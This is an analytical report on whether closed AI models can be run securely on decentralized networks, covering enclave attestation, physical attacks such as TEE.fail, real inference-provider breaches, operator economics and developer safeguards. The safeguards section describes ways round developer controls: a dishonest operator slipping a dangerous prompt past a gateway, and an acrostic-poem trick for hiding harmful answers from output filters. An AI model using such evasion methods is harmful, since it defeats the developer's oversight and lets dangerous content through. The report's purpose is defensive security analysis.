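Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a general design for running a model on someone else's machine. On a decentralized network it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the node. The operator can copy the files but can't use them without the key, which stays on a key server.
2. The node starts a loader, the program that will decrypt and run the model, inside an enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loader and the software that started with it.
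3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key that unlocks it. The processor signs an attestation, which contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the developer approved. If they are correct, it locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
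5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them through an encrypted channel to the GPU, which has a protected area and an attestation of its own.

The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can publish its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that anyone can repeat to check that the running program matches the published code. They also recommend removing unnecessary third-party components, because a bug in any of them could expose the weights.

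The most convenient key server is a cloud provider's key service, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs its own server avoids this, but has to build it securely. The key server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. On a stranger's machine, though, anyone who broke the enclave would get the key as well as the weights. The developer's own server seems the better choice for a decentralized network, because the developer could log every request and keep the server offline when no node needed a key.

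### Speed and supported chips

An enclave computes on decrypted data, so the extra work is mostly encrypting data that moves between chips. Lee and colleagues expected "very small performance overhead", and a rough calculation for GLM-5.2 supports that expectation. The node decrypts the 372 GB of weights only when it starts the model. GPUs that share the work of each layer typically exchange activations twice per layer, a total of about 2 MB per token. VentureBeat lists a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s for each GPU in one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, and sending 2 MB at that rate would take about a millionth of a second. A small fixed delay on each of the 156 exchanges per token could matter more, so a proposal should include measurements of the actual model with every protection switched on.

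Companies already sell enclave-based inference in large volumes. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that Phala, which sells only this kind of inference, handled 40 to 75 billion tokens a day for the gateway OpenRouter in the month to 11 November. That averages at least 460,000 tokens per second. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle, although the figure isn't a clean test of enclave speed because at least one of Phala's servers was running with its protection bypassed.

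The hardware is a bigger restriction. Intel offers the protection as TDX in recent Xeon server processors, and AMD offers it as SEV-SNP in its EPYC server processors. NVIDIA introduced its version with the Hopper data-center GPUs, which include the H100, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says Blackwell supports it too. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so GLM-5.2 would need at least five. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design doesn't cover the links between GPUs, but NVIDIA's newer Rubin NVL72 encrypts data across a whole rack. Gaming cards have no equivalent, which excludes most home PCs. Macs have a different kind of protection.

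### What the developer has to trust

The developer has to trust the chip maker, because anyone with the maker's signing keys could forge attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for every processor they ship. A government could then order a maker to hand them over, though the post calls this speculative.

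The firmware that starts the machine must also be secure. In an attack called BadAML, the configuration tables that the host machine supplies at startup can contain code that runs inside the protected machine and reads its private memory. On a decentralized network, the operator controls the host. Intel's firmware can include the tables in the fingerprint, but only if configured correctly.

NVIDIA's GPU protection is harder to inspect because many of its components are proprietary and undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how it works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they warn that NVIDIA layered the protection over older components to keep existing software working, which made it more complex and gave attackers more places to look for flaws.

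Finally, the developer has to trust every program inside the enclave, because an attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe. A loader that leaks weights still passes attestation if the developer approved it.

### Physical attacks

Three attacks in the autumn of 2025 showed how little equipment a server's owner needs to defeat these protections. On 30 September, researchers disclosed WireTap, which works against SGX, an older Intel enclave, on servers with DDR4 memory. Using less than $1,000 of hardware, they obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes that let them forge attestations. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a privacy-focused blockchain, and received the secret that its nodes share. In the same week, another team disclosed Battering RAM, which defeated SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to the blockchain company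 Oasis.

Phala responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX and NVIDIA's protection. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed on 28 October, undermined both. It works on newer servers with DDR5 memory and takes about 15 minutes. It costs about the same as WireTap, whereas earlier research had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. They also extracted keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

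WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The same value in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who records the traffic between the processor and memory can't read it directly, but can see when a value repeats, and the researchers worked out keys from these patterns. Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs used stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB of memory. The server version uses weaker encryption in order to cover up to 1 TB.

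An operator with a stolen signing key can make an ordinary program look like the approved loader running in a genuine enclave. The key server will then send that program the decryption key, and the operator can decrypt the whole model. The GPU's attestation doesn't prevent this because NVIDIA's attestations aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Chuang and colleagues passed off an attestation from a different computer as their own. A thief might therefore need only a supported server processor and a disk to store the weights, without a GPU powerful enough to run the model.

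Protecting the signing key alone wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took Secret Network's master key directly from an enclave, without using the processor's signing key. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft used similar patterns in encrypted data to extract model weights.

Intel and AMD responded that such attacks are outside what their products are meant to stop. SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so vulnerable machines will stay vulnerable. This weakness also rules out running the most dangerous models on this hardware in an operator's home, because RAND recommends enclaves at SL4 and SL5, but only ones that include protection against physical attacks.

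### Why the location matters

Intel and AMD designed these products for data centers, which provide the physical security. Google's centers have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so an employee would struggle to attach TEE.fail's equipment to a running server unnoticed. Someone operating a server at home could easily attach it without being noticed.

A standard attestation doesn't distinguish between these situations. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected machines, and the Ritual employee points out that anyone could run it on a basement server and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google. Phala (2025) acknowledged the same problem after TEE.fail, writing that "attestation alone doesn't prove where your confidential workloads actually run".

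The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted nodes. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or started to. Attested hardware on a permissionless network therefore fails the test that no single operator can read the weights.

### The Phala and NEAR AI incidents

Two incidents in November 2026 showed that attackers don't always need physical access. Both involved open models, so the attackers had no secret weights to steal.

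The security company Dragos uncovered the Phala incident by planting fake passwords and links in about two million prompts and watching for anyone using them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference companies without the companies' knowledge. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) confirms that it dropped three providers, and Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them.

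The breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the enclave wasn't protecting the prompts. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Steve Phillips, an independent developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala sending customers' traffic through software in bypass mode.

For secret weights, this kind of failure should be avoidable. A server in bypass mode can't prove that it is running the approved software, so a strict key server would refuse it the key, and its operator would have only encrypted files. But the key server must not have a bypass mode itself, and it must check everything that can affect the enclave. In June 2026, an attacker used a flaw in Phala's cloud service to add a malicious startup script to some protected machines. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says that the script may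 have read secrets after the machines decrypted them.

The NEAR AI incident is more worrying for a developer because the enclave worked as designed. The company served models inside the enclave with SGLang, a popular open-source program. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one server and could have read requests there on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, which were on older systems outside the enclave.

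Miller explains that the flaw was in a function that updates the model's weights. NEAR AI had never set the password that should have protected the function, and a second bug, in the company's own software, let the attacker reach the function from outside. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that the browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats on NEAR AI's enclaves, and that NEAR AI hasn't said whether the breached server handled any of them.

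The program that serves a model must be able to read its weights. If NEAR AI had been hosting a closed model, the attacker's code could probably have copied it. Sending 372 GB takes about 50 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, or just over eight hours at 100 Mbit/s. Attestation would not have helped, because the enclave was running the software that NEAR AI had approved.

Operators are in an even better position to exploit such flaws. They can study the published loader for as long as they like, send anything to their own node, or wait for someone else to find a flaw. When NEAR AI learned of the flaw described above, it updated all its servers. An anonymous operator could instead disconnect the node from the network, leave the old version running with the weights already decrypted, and use the flaw to copy them. The developer could stop giving keys to the old version, but that wouldn't protect weights already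 in memory.

### Stricter rules for the key

In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The developer signs a list of conditions. A node that requests the key receives a single-use challenge, which its processor (and its GPU if required) must include in the attestation so that the node can't reuse an old attestation. The key server then checks the signatures, their revocation status, and the software's fingerprint.

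OPAQUE says it completed this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs on an ordinary computer with made-up attestations, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

The standard could prevent careless mistakes, such as giving a key to a server in bypass mode. It can't detect a forged attestation made with a stolen signing key, because the signature is valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

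### Darkbloom's Macs

Darkbloom would bring in consumer machines that can't run TDX or NVIDIA's protection. Eigen Labs says each Mac has a key inside Apple's secure hardware, and attestations trace back to Apple. It also says requests arrive encrypted, and the operating system blocks the owner from attaching a debugger to the program that runs the model or reading its memory.

The secure hardware protects the key, but macOS has to protect the model while it runs. The Ritual employee likens the strength of this barrier to that of a hardened Linux container, a common way of separating programs on a server. An owner who got around macOS's protections could read the memory. Apple puts the memory in the same package as the processor, which probably makes the traffic between them harder to intercept than on a server with removable memory. But Darkbloom promises only to remove "the practical software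 paths" to users' data. This may be enough for someone who wants a private chat on a cheap service. A thief after a frontier model would have much more reason to look for flaws in macOS, and could test any they found on their own Mac.

### Audits and mathematical proofs

Publishing the code lets outsiders look for flaws before an attacker does. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only one piece of NEAR AI's software stood between those functions and outside requests. But they missed the two bugs that the attacker combined in November. Miller describes another flaw, in the encryption of the AI service Venice, that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed since March.

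More money would help. Miller found only one professional audit of the software that Phala and NEAR AI share, and no bug bounties for private inference services. A frontier developer could pay for both. It could also write a much smaller loader that runs only its own model, instead of adapting a general program like SGLang.

The strongest assurance would be a mathematical proof that the loader can't leak the weights. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) presents two early systems that prove related properties for prompts. Bastion covers a simple program that runs models with the layout of Llama 2 7B. It proves that the program can't create or change files and can write output only to one private channel. A developer would want much the same guarantee for weights, plus a check on what goes through that channel. Verity proves more about how the program handles each request, but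 for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 is over 1,000 times as large and runs on many GPUs with proprietary software. Even a complete proof would assume that the hardware works, so it wouldn't stop TEE.fail.

### Checking where the processor is

Chuang and colleagues recommend that networks verify the location of the hardware or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel has published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A developer could then release keys only to processors endorsed by companies it trusts. The statement's value depends on who signs it, because a home operator could also sign one. Intel had not shipped the tools when the Ritual employee wrote the post, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

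Proof of Cloud, which Phala and several other projects support, instead has witnesses visit a provider and confirm that it has particular processors. The witnesses must check each processor, and a visit can't show what the owner will do with the machine later. The project also plans continuous monitoring, but only the human checks were operating at the time of the post.

A processor that destroyed its own keys when someone tampered with it would solve more of the problem. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Building the signing component alone should take four years. For now, location checks can make attested hardware much safer, but only by excluding the unknown operators that a permissionless network is meant to admit.

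### Spreading attested shards over several operators

A network could also put one shard in each enclave, so that breaking into a single node would reveal only part of the model. This would run about as fast as ordinary readable shards, and operators could no longer simply copy the shards to disk.

Attested hardware would improve security only slightly on a permissionless network. An attacker with six machines could still collect shards over time, as they could with readable shards, but would also have to extract keys from each machine. At 15 minutes per machine, that adds an hour and a half of work, and the attacker can use the same equipment on all six.

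The arrangement is much more promising when the developer knows the companies involved. Suppose six companies each run part of the model in guarded data centers, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking its part in a given year. The chance that all six leak in the same year is one in a trillion. If each company held the whole model, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6%.

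The one-in-a-trillion figure is far too optimistic because the companies would probably run the same loader on the same kinds of chip. If the loader has a 0.5% chance per year of a flaw that lets an attacker into all six enclaves, the yearly risk is at least 0.5%. Using different processors and separately written loaders would reduce this risk, but someone would have to write and audit each version. The companies could also put secret shares inside the enclaves, so that even two dishonest companies would have to break their own hardware before combining shares, but this would bring back the delays of secret-shared inference.

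Attested hardware therefore works best with a small group of known companies in guarded buildings, a list of approved processors, and a key server that the developer controls. There it adds a useful barrier against employees without physical access to the machines and hackers who take over the host's ordinary software. Dionna Glaze, who worked on these protections at Google, has argued that their real purpose is to make it technically impractical for anyone to force a cloud company to disclose customers' data. Glaze thinks using them to avoid having to trust the host is a bad idea.

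## Working out who would pay

A secure network would still need operators who earn enough to keep their machines running and a developer who gains enough to accept the remaining risk. Open models give some idea of what operators could earn, because both scattered nodes and data centers run GLM-5.2 and its close relatives.

### What a token costs

Shard's 30 tokens per second add up to about 2.6 million a day. *GLM-5.2 Is Cheap Because It's Subsidized, Not Efficient* (Quimby, 2026) quotes a June price of $4.40 per million output tokens. At that price, Shard's seven GPUs would earn about $11.40 a day in total.

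Renting the GPUs would cost far more. In early September, the rental service Spheron offered eight cards of the type leyten used for as little as $8.88 an hour, down from $15.20 about a week earlier. At the lower price, seven cards would cost $186 a day, 16 times what they would earn.

People who already own the cards only have to cover their running costs. If each machine draws 400 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the seven use about $10 of electricity a day. That leaves each owner 19 cents a day, before paying for internet access or wear.

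Data centers are much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2's successor at $0.012 to $0.036 per million tokens, depending on the chip. But these figures count input and output tokens together, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* (2026) says the test replays coding sessions in which most of each request comes from a cache.

An older test is easier to compare with Shard. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* covers models of the same size, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. With about 2,250 requests running at once, the cost was $0.049 per million total tokens, or $0.44 per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output. These figures assume a large cloud company that owns its chips, at a cost of about $1.86 per chip per hour. Spheron rents out a similar chip for about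 $11 an hour, which would raise the cost to roughly $2.60 per million output tokens.

Data centers are cheaper mainly because many users share each chip. A chip reads the model's weights from memory for every pass, and one reading can serve many users. *DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that generating the next token took 66.6 ms for one text and 89.1 ms for 128 texts, so the larger batch produced 96 times as many tokens per second. The gain would be smaller for GLM-5.2, at least at first, because different users' tokens need different experts.

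Shard would cover the lower rent if it could serve 17 readers at 30 tokens per second each, but the operators' internet connections might not allow this. If the small model's seven guesses yield three tokens per trip, each reader needs about 8 Mbit/s of upload capacity at every node, so a 100 Mbit/s connection can serve only 12 readers.

| Arrangement | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Shard, 1 reader, rented GPUs | $72 |
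| Shard, 12 readers, rented GPUs | $6 |
| Shard, 100 readers, rented GPUs | $0.72 |
| Data center, about 2,250 requests, rented chips | $2.60 |
| Data center, about 2,250 requests, owned chips | $0.44 |

The 100-reader case would need about 800 Mbit/s of upload capacity at every node, and leyten's reported speeds are for a single reader. The comparison also favors Shard, because only the data-center figures include processing long prompts.

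With 12 readers, people who own their cards could still earn about $18 a day each after electricity if the customers turn up and the price holds, but both are uncertain. Data centers could cut their prices a lot before losing money, and they are faster. Baseten's *How we built the world's fastest API for GLM-5.2* (2026) reports over 280 tokens per second for each user.

### Work that can wait

Scattered nodes compete better on offline work, such as labelling a large set of documents overnight. Wu and colleagues built DeServe for such jobs and ran it on machines in the eastern and western United States, with a delay of 58 ms between them. A standard program, vLLM, produced 89 output tokens per second in one data center but 37 across the country. DeServe's output fell only from 445 to 434, and was 443 with a simulated delay of 256 ms.

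DeServe divides the waiting requests into several batches so that the GPUs can work on one batch while the activations for another cross the country. Having more batches would normally make each one smaller, because they all share the GPU's memory. DeServe avoids this by moving the stored results for waiting batches into the computer's ordinary memory and bringing them back just before the GPU needs them.

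Wu and colleagues also calculated how many tokens per second a group of eight GPUs would have to process to break even, at a price of $0.90 per million tokens:

| Source of the eight GPUs | Cost per hour | Tokens per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $13.88 | 4,283 |
| RunPod, a rental marketplace | $5.52 | 1,704 |
| io.net, a decentralized GPU network | $3.69 | 1,139 |
| Owners who would otherwise mine cryptocurrency | $0.35 | 108 |

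These thresholds count both input and output tokens. DeServe's test used about equal amounts of each, for a total of roughly 870 tokens per second. If eight gaming cards matched that speed, they would earn about $2.80 an hour, which is eight times what their owners could make from mining but less than it costs to rent the same cards through io.net.

The $0.35 may not include all the electricity, since eight RTX 4090 cards can draw 3.6 kilowatts, which costs $0.54 an hour at the rate used above. Offline customers also expect a discount. Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI charges half price for answers that can take up to 24 hours, but owners of idle cards would make a profit even at that discount.

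A closed model couldn't safely run on this cheap supply, because gaming cards can't protect the weights, and secret sharing would cost thousands of dollars per million tokens in data traffic.

### Volunteers, paid operators and token rewards

Petals and Mesh LLM rely on volunteers, who may contribute a machine because they want to use the models themselves or keep them available to everyone. Delphi Digital notes that Petals never solved the incentive problem. A closed model would give volunteers less reason to join, since they would be donating electricity to a company that could charge them for the model or take it away.

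Darkbloom pays its operators in ordinary money. According to Eigen Labs, Mac owners keep all the revenue from requests during the public test, and the price is $0.165 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B. They can also earn a base reward of $10 to $40 a month from a fixed pool for staying online.

The base reward may matter more than customer payments. In mid-2026 Delphi Digital reported that Darkbloom had served over 600 million tokens in total, with a peak of about 250 nodes. At the current Gemma price, 600 million tokens would bring in $99. Base rewards for 250 Macs would cost at least $2,500 a month.

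Other networks pay operators with newly created crypto tokens. Bittensor, the network that Chutes belongs to, is divided into 128 projects called subnets. Bittensor creates 3,600 units of its currency, TAO, each day, according to DefiLlama's *TAO*. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) explains that each subnet's share depends on how much TAO investors move into or out of it.

Subsidies in newly issued cryptocurrency can keep operators in business with few customers. According to MEXC, the research firm Pine Analytics estimated that Chutes received about $52 million a year in new TAO and $1.3 million to $2.4 million from customers. Pine put Chutes' unsubsidised cost at $1.41 per million tokens, compared with $0.88 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Together AI.

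Pine's ratio of 22 to 40 dollars of subsidy for every dollar from customers now looks too high. DefiLlama (2026) records $3.5 million of Chutes revenue from January to August, equivalent to $5.3 million a year, although this includes inference that sponsors paid for. Miners also receive only part of the new tokens. *Bittensor and TAO* reports that about 41% goes to miners, the same to validators (who check the miners' work) and their backers, and the rest to subnet owners. At that rate, Chutes' miners would get about $21 million a year, four times the customer revenue. Counting only their share, the unsubsidised cost falls to about $0.58 per million tokens, a competitive price for some models.

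Bittensor's supporters also argue, in TAO Daily's *"The $TAO Bear Case" and the Rebuttal*, that critics wrongly treat new TAO as going straight to participants. Gaspar says new TAO goes into each subnet's trading pool, while miners receive the subnet's own token. Their pay therefore depends on what investors will pay for that token, and the price of Chutes' token fell 35% in the 30 days to 26 November.

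Two other networks have tried to tie operators' pay more closely to demand:

- io.net had set aside 300 million tokens for rewards under a model that its *ionet Tokenomics Litepaper* calls "inflationary". Since June 2026 it has issued tokens only when operators' pay falls short of a dollar target, according to DEXTools' *io.net Overhauls Tokenomics With Demand-Linked Incentive Dynamic Engine* (2026). A sponsored release, The Defiant's *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal*, reports an $8 million contract with a business customer and over 4 billion tokens of AI inference a day.
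- Akash, which rents out whole machines, planned from the start to subsidise under-used providers with new tokens, which Akash Network described as "borrowing from the future". Akash Network says customers spent $3.15 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the number of new leases rose 27%, but revenue from them fell 45% to about $253,000, according to figures from the research firm Messari that MEXC reports. Since March, customers' payments have automatically bought Akash's token on the open market, as Akash Network (2026) explains.

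These are small businesses by the standards of the AI industry. CoreWeave, an ordinary GPU cloud company, had revenue of $3.66 billion in one quarter (Jones, 2026, *CoreWeave Earnings*). At that rate, it takes in as much in a little over three hours as Chutes does in a year. CoreWeave also lost $709 million that quarter, so decentralized networks aren't alone in relying on investors' money.

For a closed model, the source of operators' income affects security as well as cost. If they are paid in a token and its price collapses, many could lose most of their income at once while still holding whatever parts of the model they have copied. A stolen shard would then be worth more to them than staying in the network.

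### What the developer would gain

The networks have little to offer a frontier developer, though a shortage of chips is a plausible reason to look beyond the big cloud companies. Chutes processes about 101 billion tokens a day, according to MEXC's report. At the rate in SemiAnalysis' GLM-5.3 test, one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips could process about 325 billion a day. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the test relies heavily on cached text, but it suggests that a few racks could match the whole network's volume.

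There are far more idle home computers. Eigen Labs says Apple has shipped over 100 million suitable Macs since 2020, and that they sit idle an average of 18 hours a day. But few have enough memory for a frontier model, and Apple's protections are weaker than a closed model needs. Chips with stronger protection are mostly in data centers already, where a developer could rent them under an ordinary contract.

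A network's lower prices would also have to outweigh the added risk of theft. Quimby cites a price of $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Opus. If a closed model costs $2.60 per million output tokens to run on rented chips, as GLM-5.1 does, a network that halved this would save the developer $1.30, about 5% of Opus's price. At 10 billion output tokens a day, the developer would save $4.7 million a year. For a model worth $500 million, an extra 1% chance of theft each year would cost $5 million on average, which cancels the saving. With readable shards on a permissionless network, the chance would be far higher than 1%.

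A network might also help a developer reach new customers, but Delphi Digital doubts there are many. It expects consumers to keep their subscriptions and large companies to avoid these networks for now, leaving mainly start-ups and perhaps AI agents that buy their own computing. A developer can already reach these customers through its own service or a cloud company.

Smaller developers have more to gain. In July, Chutes began letting other Bittensor projects run models on its network while keeping their code and weights private, and one project, ChronoSeek, has already joined. Such a project may have no contract with a big cloud company, and its model may be worth too little to attract a serious thief. It may also benefit from staying within Bittensor, where its investors and partners are.

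Delphi Digital sees resistance to censorship as the main reason for decentralized inference, with cheaper tokens and privacy secondary. Its example is an open model that governments try to ban after people have already downloaded thousands of copies. But a closed model's developer is a known company, which a government can order to stop sending decryption keys. The government can force the developer to stop every node unless the developer lacks that power, in which case the network fails the test that the developer can withdraw the model. A developer prepared to give up that control could publish the weights and avoid the cost of protecting them.

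### Could deposits deter theft?

Many crypto networks require operators to lock up a deposit, or stake, which they lose if they cheat. To deter theft, the deposits would have to be worth more than the model. Suppose a model is worth $500 million to a thief and six operators can rebuild it by combining their shards. If they split the proceeds equally, each would get about $83 million, so each deposit would have to exceed that.

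This assumes that the network always catches them. If the chance of getting caught is q, the deposit D has to satisfy

D > V / (n × q),

where V is the model's value to the thieves and n is the number of operators who share it. With a 10% chance of getting caught, each deposit would have to exceed $833 million.

The chance that operators are penalized for stealing the weights may be close to zero, because they can copy and combine their shards while continuing to send correct answers. In DeServe's design, a customer who receives a wrong answer can use the operator's signature on it to claim the deposit. Stealing the weights doesn't produce a wrong answer, so it doesn't trigger this penalty.

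A developer could give each node a slightly different version of the weights, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. This might catch a thief who published the model, but not one who used it in secret and never showed anyone the weights. Further training might erase the differences. The network would also need a fair way to settle disputes, since a hacker's break-in could cost an operator $83 million.

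The deposits would be expensive even if they worked. With four copies of each of six shards, 24 operators would have to lock up $2 billion in total. If they could earn 5% on that money elsewhere, they would give up $100 million a year and want the network to compensate them. The deposits would also have to be in something more stable than a small network's own token. All of Chutes' tokens were worth about $70 million in late November, less than one of these deposits.

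An operator who copied the weights might also wait to get their deposit back before using or selling the copy. To prevent this, the network would have to hold the deposit for as long as the weights were valuable, possibly for years after the operator left.

The model may be worth less than $500 million to some thieves, since a stolen model is hard to sell openly. If six criminals could get only $12 million for it, deposits of just over $2 million each would be enough to deter them, again assuming that the theft is certain to be detected. A foreign government might value the model at far more than its market price and be willing to lose any deposit.

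Reputation can replace part of the deposit, because an operator caught stealing loses future income. At a 5% discount rate, a steady profit of $5 million a year is worth $100 million today, so a company earning that much has more to lose than its $83 million share of the model. The owner of a 512 GB Mac on Darkbloom gets a base reward of at most $480 a year, worth $9,600 at the same discount rate. On a permissionless network, the owner may be able to rejoin under another name and start earning that reward again.

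Contracts make the threat stronger, because a court can order an operator to hand over records that no network software could obtain. But the developer needs to know whom to sue, and the operator must be in a country whose courts will enforce the judgment. Even then, few home operators could pay $83 million.

A network that relied on reputation and contracts would therefore have to check its operators' identities and reject most applicants. It could let anyone run open models but reserve the proprietary one for approved companies. The open part of the network could still bring in customers and handle payments, but the developer would rely on the approved companies to protect the weights, much as it already relies on cloud providers.

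## Controlling use and withdrawing the model

Even if the weights stay secret, the developer has to control what people do with the model. On its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, ban accounts, update the model and switch it off. On a decentralized network, these powers depend on who can read the prompts and outputs and whether operators follow the developer's instructions.

### Where safeguards run today

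The refusals a developer trains into a model are part of its weights, but filters and monitoring software are separate programs. Filters check prompts before the model processes them and answers before the user sees them. Monitoring software looks for patterns across an account's activity, because someone can split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. These programs need readable text, so they usually run on servers that the developer or its cloud host controls.

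A network could keep this arrangement by sending every request through a gateway that the developer runs. The gateway would check the prompt, attach a signed permit, pass the request to the nodes and check the answer on its way back. To ban a customer, the developer would stop issuing permits for that account, and honest nodes would reject any request without a permit.

With readable shards, a dishonest operator could get around the gateway without stealing the whole model. Suppose the operator holds the first and last of six shards and is also a customer. The operator asks the gateway for a recipe and receives a permit, but then feeds a dangerous prompt into the first shard. The four honest operators in the middle see a valid permit and activations they can't easily interpret. The dishonest operator collects the answer to the dangerous prompt from the last shard and sends the gateway a recipe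 written by a small open model. To catch this, the developer has to check which model produced the recipe.

Attested hardware lets the developer run the filters inside the enclave, next to the model, and receive only the conversations they flag. Monitoring an account is harder because its requests may go to many nodes, so each enclave would have to report some information to a central server.

### Filtering text that nobody can read

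In PUMA and FuseFSS, the user's device splits the prompt into secret shares, so neither the nodes nor the developer can read it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that efficient private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". They suggest access control, rate limits and checks on outputs when the system deliberately reveals them.

Access control and rate limits don't require readable prompts, because nodes can check for a permit and count an account's requests without reading them. But a developer that can't read prompts or answers has little evidence for deciding whom to ban, and any reasonable rate limit may still let through a single dangerous answer.

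Checking the outputs would provide some of that evidence. PUMA's nodes normally send their shares of the answer to the user's device. They would have to send them to an auditor first, who would combine the shares, read the answer and decide whether to pass it on. This would catch an answer that openly explains how to make a weapon, but it has two weaknesses:

- The auditor lacks context. "Yes, but use the second one and heat it for longer" could be about soup or explosives.
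- The user can hide the answer. The prompt might tell the model to write a poem in which the first letters of the lines spell out the instructions. Users can try this on ordinary services too, but there a filter can read the request for a hidden message.

Output checks also reduce the user's privacy, since answers often repeat much of the question.

A developer can avoid most of this conflict if it doesn't promise users privacy from itself. Its gateway can read and check each prompt, split it into shares, and later recombine the answer. The nodes still can't read the weights or the conversation, and the developer sees as much as it does today. Monitoring therefore conflicts with hiding prompts from the developer, but not with hiding weights from operators. If a proposal promises both monitoring and complete privacy for users, the developer should ask who will read the answers.

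The network would also have to stop nodes from changing an approved prompt. Suppose the gateway approves a token with the number 7 and splits it into shares of 52 and 55, which add up to 7 because totals wrap at 100. An operator who is also the customer knows that the token is 7. By changing the first share from 52 to 54, the operator turns the token into 9 without needing to see the other share. Protocols designed to detect cheating nodes can prevent this, but those that assume nodes follow the rules cannot.

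### Checking answers by rerunning them

Repeating some of a node's work takes fewer resources than any other way for a developer to check it. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses about 1% of the resources needed to produce the original answer. The checker already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. It then compares its activations with samples of the node's activations.

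The numbers won't match exactly because different chips round differently, so the checker has to allow small differences. This gives a dishonest node a little room to change the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces the activations to a compact fingerprint that can reveal unauthorized changes. Wang and colleagues report that each fingerprint takes 258 bytes and covers 32 tokens.

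VeriLLM has other nodes check the answers, and it relies on most nodes in the network being honest. With a closed model, the developer should check the answers itself to avoid giving other nodes the weights. Checking an answer takes 1% of the compute needed to generate it, so the developer could check every answer and would probably catch the operator who returned a recipe written by a small model.

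### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets users and regulators check an answer without having the weights. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that those weights generated the answer. The proof is a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that is much quicker to check than the original calculation is to repeat. A zkSNARK can also keep some inputs secret, in this case the weights, from the person checking.

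Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
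| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Sending the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

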